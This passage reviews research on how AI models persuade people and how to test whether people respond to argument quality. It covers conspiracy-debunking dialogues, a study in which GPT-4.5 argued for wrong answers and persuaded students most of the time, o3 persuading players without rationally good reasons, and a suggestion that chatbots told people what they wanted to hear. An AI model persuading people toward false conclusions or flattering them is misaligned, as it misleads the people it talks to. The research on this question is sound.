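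To check that quality was the same, the researchers had a model summarise each argument in one sentence, converted the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning, and plotted them. The summaries from different conditions overlapped closely. This shows that the arguments made similar points, but arguments that make the same point can differ greatly in quality. "Immigration helps the economy" is a fair summary of both a careful comparison of forty cities and a story about someone's neighbour, because a one-sentence summary leaves out most of the evidence that makes one argument better than the other.

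*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to varying quality itself. The study included 2,193 Americans, most of whom discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model that argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained about as effective when they told people that the AI was meant to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the dialogue with a single message. It became substantially less effective only when they told it to persuade people without facts or arguments.

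This is good evidence that people need to hear something that looks like a reason, but weaker evidence that they respond to better reasons. No group heard arguments based on bad evidence, so the experiment couldn't show whether irrelevant statistics would have worked as well as relevant ones. In the conversations, factual argument was associated with larger changes in belief, while rapport and storytelling were not, but the researchers hadn't assigned these differences at random.

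The result may not extend to political disagreements about values. The AI in this experiment always argued against a conspiracy theory, which evidence can show is false, but evidence alone can't show that the death penalty is wrong. A similar difference may explain why the two disclosure experiments gave different results. Knowing that the AI wanted to persuade them hardly affected people who heard evidence against a conspiracy theory, but it did affect people who talked to the campaign chatbot. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

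### Questions with a right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can compare arguments for the correct answer with arguments for an incorrect one without asking anyone to rate them. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered them and then discussed five with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. After each conversation, the students learned which answer was correct.

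In the last of the five conversations, the AI always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% of the time when it argued for the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students' accuracy did not improve, with 51% answering correctly before the conversations and 47% after.

Across four experiments, arguments for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their answer. An AI's track record mattered when people received feedback. Without feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

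These results don't show that the students ignored reasons. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or a bad inference, but someone who has never studied physics may be unable to find it. GPT-4.5 may have written equally plausible explanations for both answers. Jones and colleagues had also chosen questions that people found difficult, and the last conversation was about one the student was unsure about.

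A true conclusion doesn't guarantee a good argument either. In one conversation from the last experiment, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to argue for the correct answer, and the participant was persuaded. That shouldn't count as a success for good arguments. So even when the correct answers are known, comparing true and false conclusions is only a rough test of how people respond to argument quality. On abortion there is no agreed correct answer, so this test isn't available.

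*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) created right answers by specifying in advance how much players should value each outcome of a game. An AI model tried to get a player to choose a particular option, and the researchers used these values to calculate what a perfectly rational player would choose after reading the same messages. In one version, OpenAI's o3 persuaded 51% of human players, but its messages would have persuaded the rational player only 2% of the time.

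Most of o3's success in that version therefore can't have come from giving people reasons that were good under the game's rules. This method doesn't require anyone to rate the quality of arguments, but it works only because the players don't bring their own values to the game. Some players may also have misunderstood or forgotten the rules, which is different from being open to manipulation.

### Two audiences, one result

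Participants in political experiments bring their own values, which can make comparisons of strong and weak arguments misleading. Suppose a chatbot argues for abolishing the death penalty. A panel of liberals labels some of its arguments strong and others weak, and researchers test them on people who share the panel's values but are undecided about the death penalty. The strong arguments move the participants 6 points towards abolition and the weak ones move them 2 points, so the researchers conclude that the participants respond to reasons.

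But suppose the panel preferred arguments that were well reasoned and also appealed to protecting innocent people, a value its members cared about. The arguments it called weak were badly reasoned and appealed to saving public money, which mattered less to them. The strong and weak arguments then differ in two ways. If Q is 1 for a well-reasoned argument and 0 for a badly reasoned one, and F is 1 for an argument that fits the participant's values and 0 for one that doesn't, we can write:

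change in attitude = 2 + (r × Q) + (v × F)

Here r is the effect of good reasoning and v is the effect of congenial values. The strong arguments produce a change of 2 + r + v and the weak ones a change of 2, so the gap of 4 points shows only that r + v = 4. An audience swayed only by good reasoning (r = 4, v = 0) gives the same result as one swayed only by congenial values (r = 0, v = 4). Testing more people would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't separate r from v.

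This problem is separate from the circularity of pretests, because even if the panel's strong arguments really were better, the experiment couldn't show that their quality persuaded people.

### Crossing quality with values

The solution is to include the two missing combinations, which are good arguments that appeal to uncongenial values and bad arguments that appeal to congenial ones. The researcher creates the difference in quality by building a specific flaw into the evidence, so that no panel has to decide which arguments are strong. For example:

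| | Protecting innocent people | Saving public money |
|---|---|---|
| Well reasoned | DNA tests have cleared prisoners on death row whose convictions had survived several appeals. | In a comparison of similar murder cases, the ones where prosecutors sought the death penalty cost far more. |
| Badly reasoned | A prisoner on death row has a brother who says he is innocent. | One death penalty trial cost more than the average burglary trial. |

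The researcher measures participants' values and then gives each person one of the four arguments at random. It helps to recruit some people who care more about public money and others who care more about protecting the innocent. Each argument then fits the values of some participants and not others, so the results don't depend on one topic having better material.

The next table shows how far the arguments would move four imaginary audiences.

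| Audience | Good reasoning, congenial value | Bad reasoning, congenial value | Good reasoning, uncongenial value | Bad reasoning, uncongenial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to reasoning | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Responds only to values | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Responds to reasoning, but only where it shares the value | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Responds somewhat to each | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The original experiment included only the first and last columns, where all four audiences look identical. The audiences differ only in the middle columns. Good arguments do 4 points better than bad ones with the audience that responds only to reasoning, whichever value they appeal to, but no better with the audience that responds only to values.

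An audience may respond to reasoning only when it shares the value behind the argument, which isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality or manipulation. For example, people who don't think public money should affect decisions about life and death have no reason to change their minds when they learn how much trials cost. They might look biased because they ignore excellent evidence about costs. A better test is whether argument quality makes a difference among people who accept the value behind the argument.

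So researchers need to look at all four results, not just the averages. In the last two rows, good reasoning and a congenial value each add 2 points on average, although the audiences behave quite differently.

If individual changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, the design needs about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average quality effect of 4 points. Distinguishing the last two audiences takes about 3,100. AI researchers can afford samples of this size, since their experiments often have many more participants.

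Hackenburg and colleagues tested information and appeals to values in separate prompts. Moral reframing persuaded less than the basic prompt, but this is only weak evidence that congenial values matter little, because the number of factual claims wasn't held constant across prompts. Models with the information prompt made more factual claims than models with any other prompt, including moral reframing. A fair comparison would give people equally good evidence with and without an appeal to their values.

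The two-by-two design can show whether people respond to the quality of the evidence, but not to the quality of the moral premises. A researcher can damage the evidence for a factual claim without much controversy, but there is no similar way to produce a good and a bad version of "the state may never kill a prisoner".

### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

Hewitt and colleagues propose a test that requires no ratings of arguments. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens state their views on some policies. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and state their views again. If this is a legitimate way for people to change their minds, researchers can test whether conversations with AI change opinions in the same direction.

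The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and AI chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade anyone.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant both for the proposals about chatbots and for those about other political issues. It didn't appear among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel, so merely using a chatbot can't explain it.

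Deliberation in the polls had reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

The benchmark is appealing because people who disagree about taxes can still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair procedure. But it assumes that deliberation changes minds mainly through good reasons, not through social pressure or slanted briefing materials, and that the evidence is much the same now as when the poll took place. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll, and they expect other results to become outdated too.

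The benchmark's main weakness is that two processes can move opinions in the same direction for different reasons. Suppose a deliberative poll raises support for a carbon tax by 5 points because participants learn how it would affect emissions, and a chatbot raises support by the same amount by telling people that everyone they admire is in favour. Both would score equally well on the benchmark, although the chatbot gave no evidence about the tax. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes in opinion don't imply a similar mechanism.

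The two processes could also share a bias. Experts write the briefing materials for the polls, and AI models learn partly from what experts have written. If experts lean one way on energy policy, both processes may push people in that direction, and the match between them would look like a sign of good reasoning. A chatbot could also score badly for giving people important new evidence, if that evidence moves them away from the result of an older poll.
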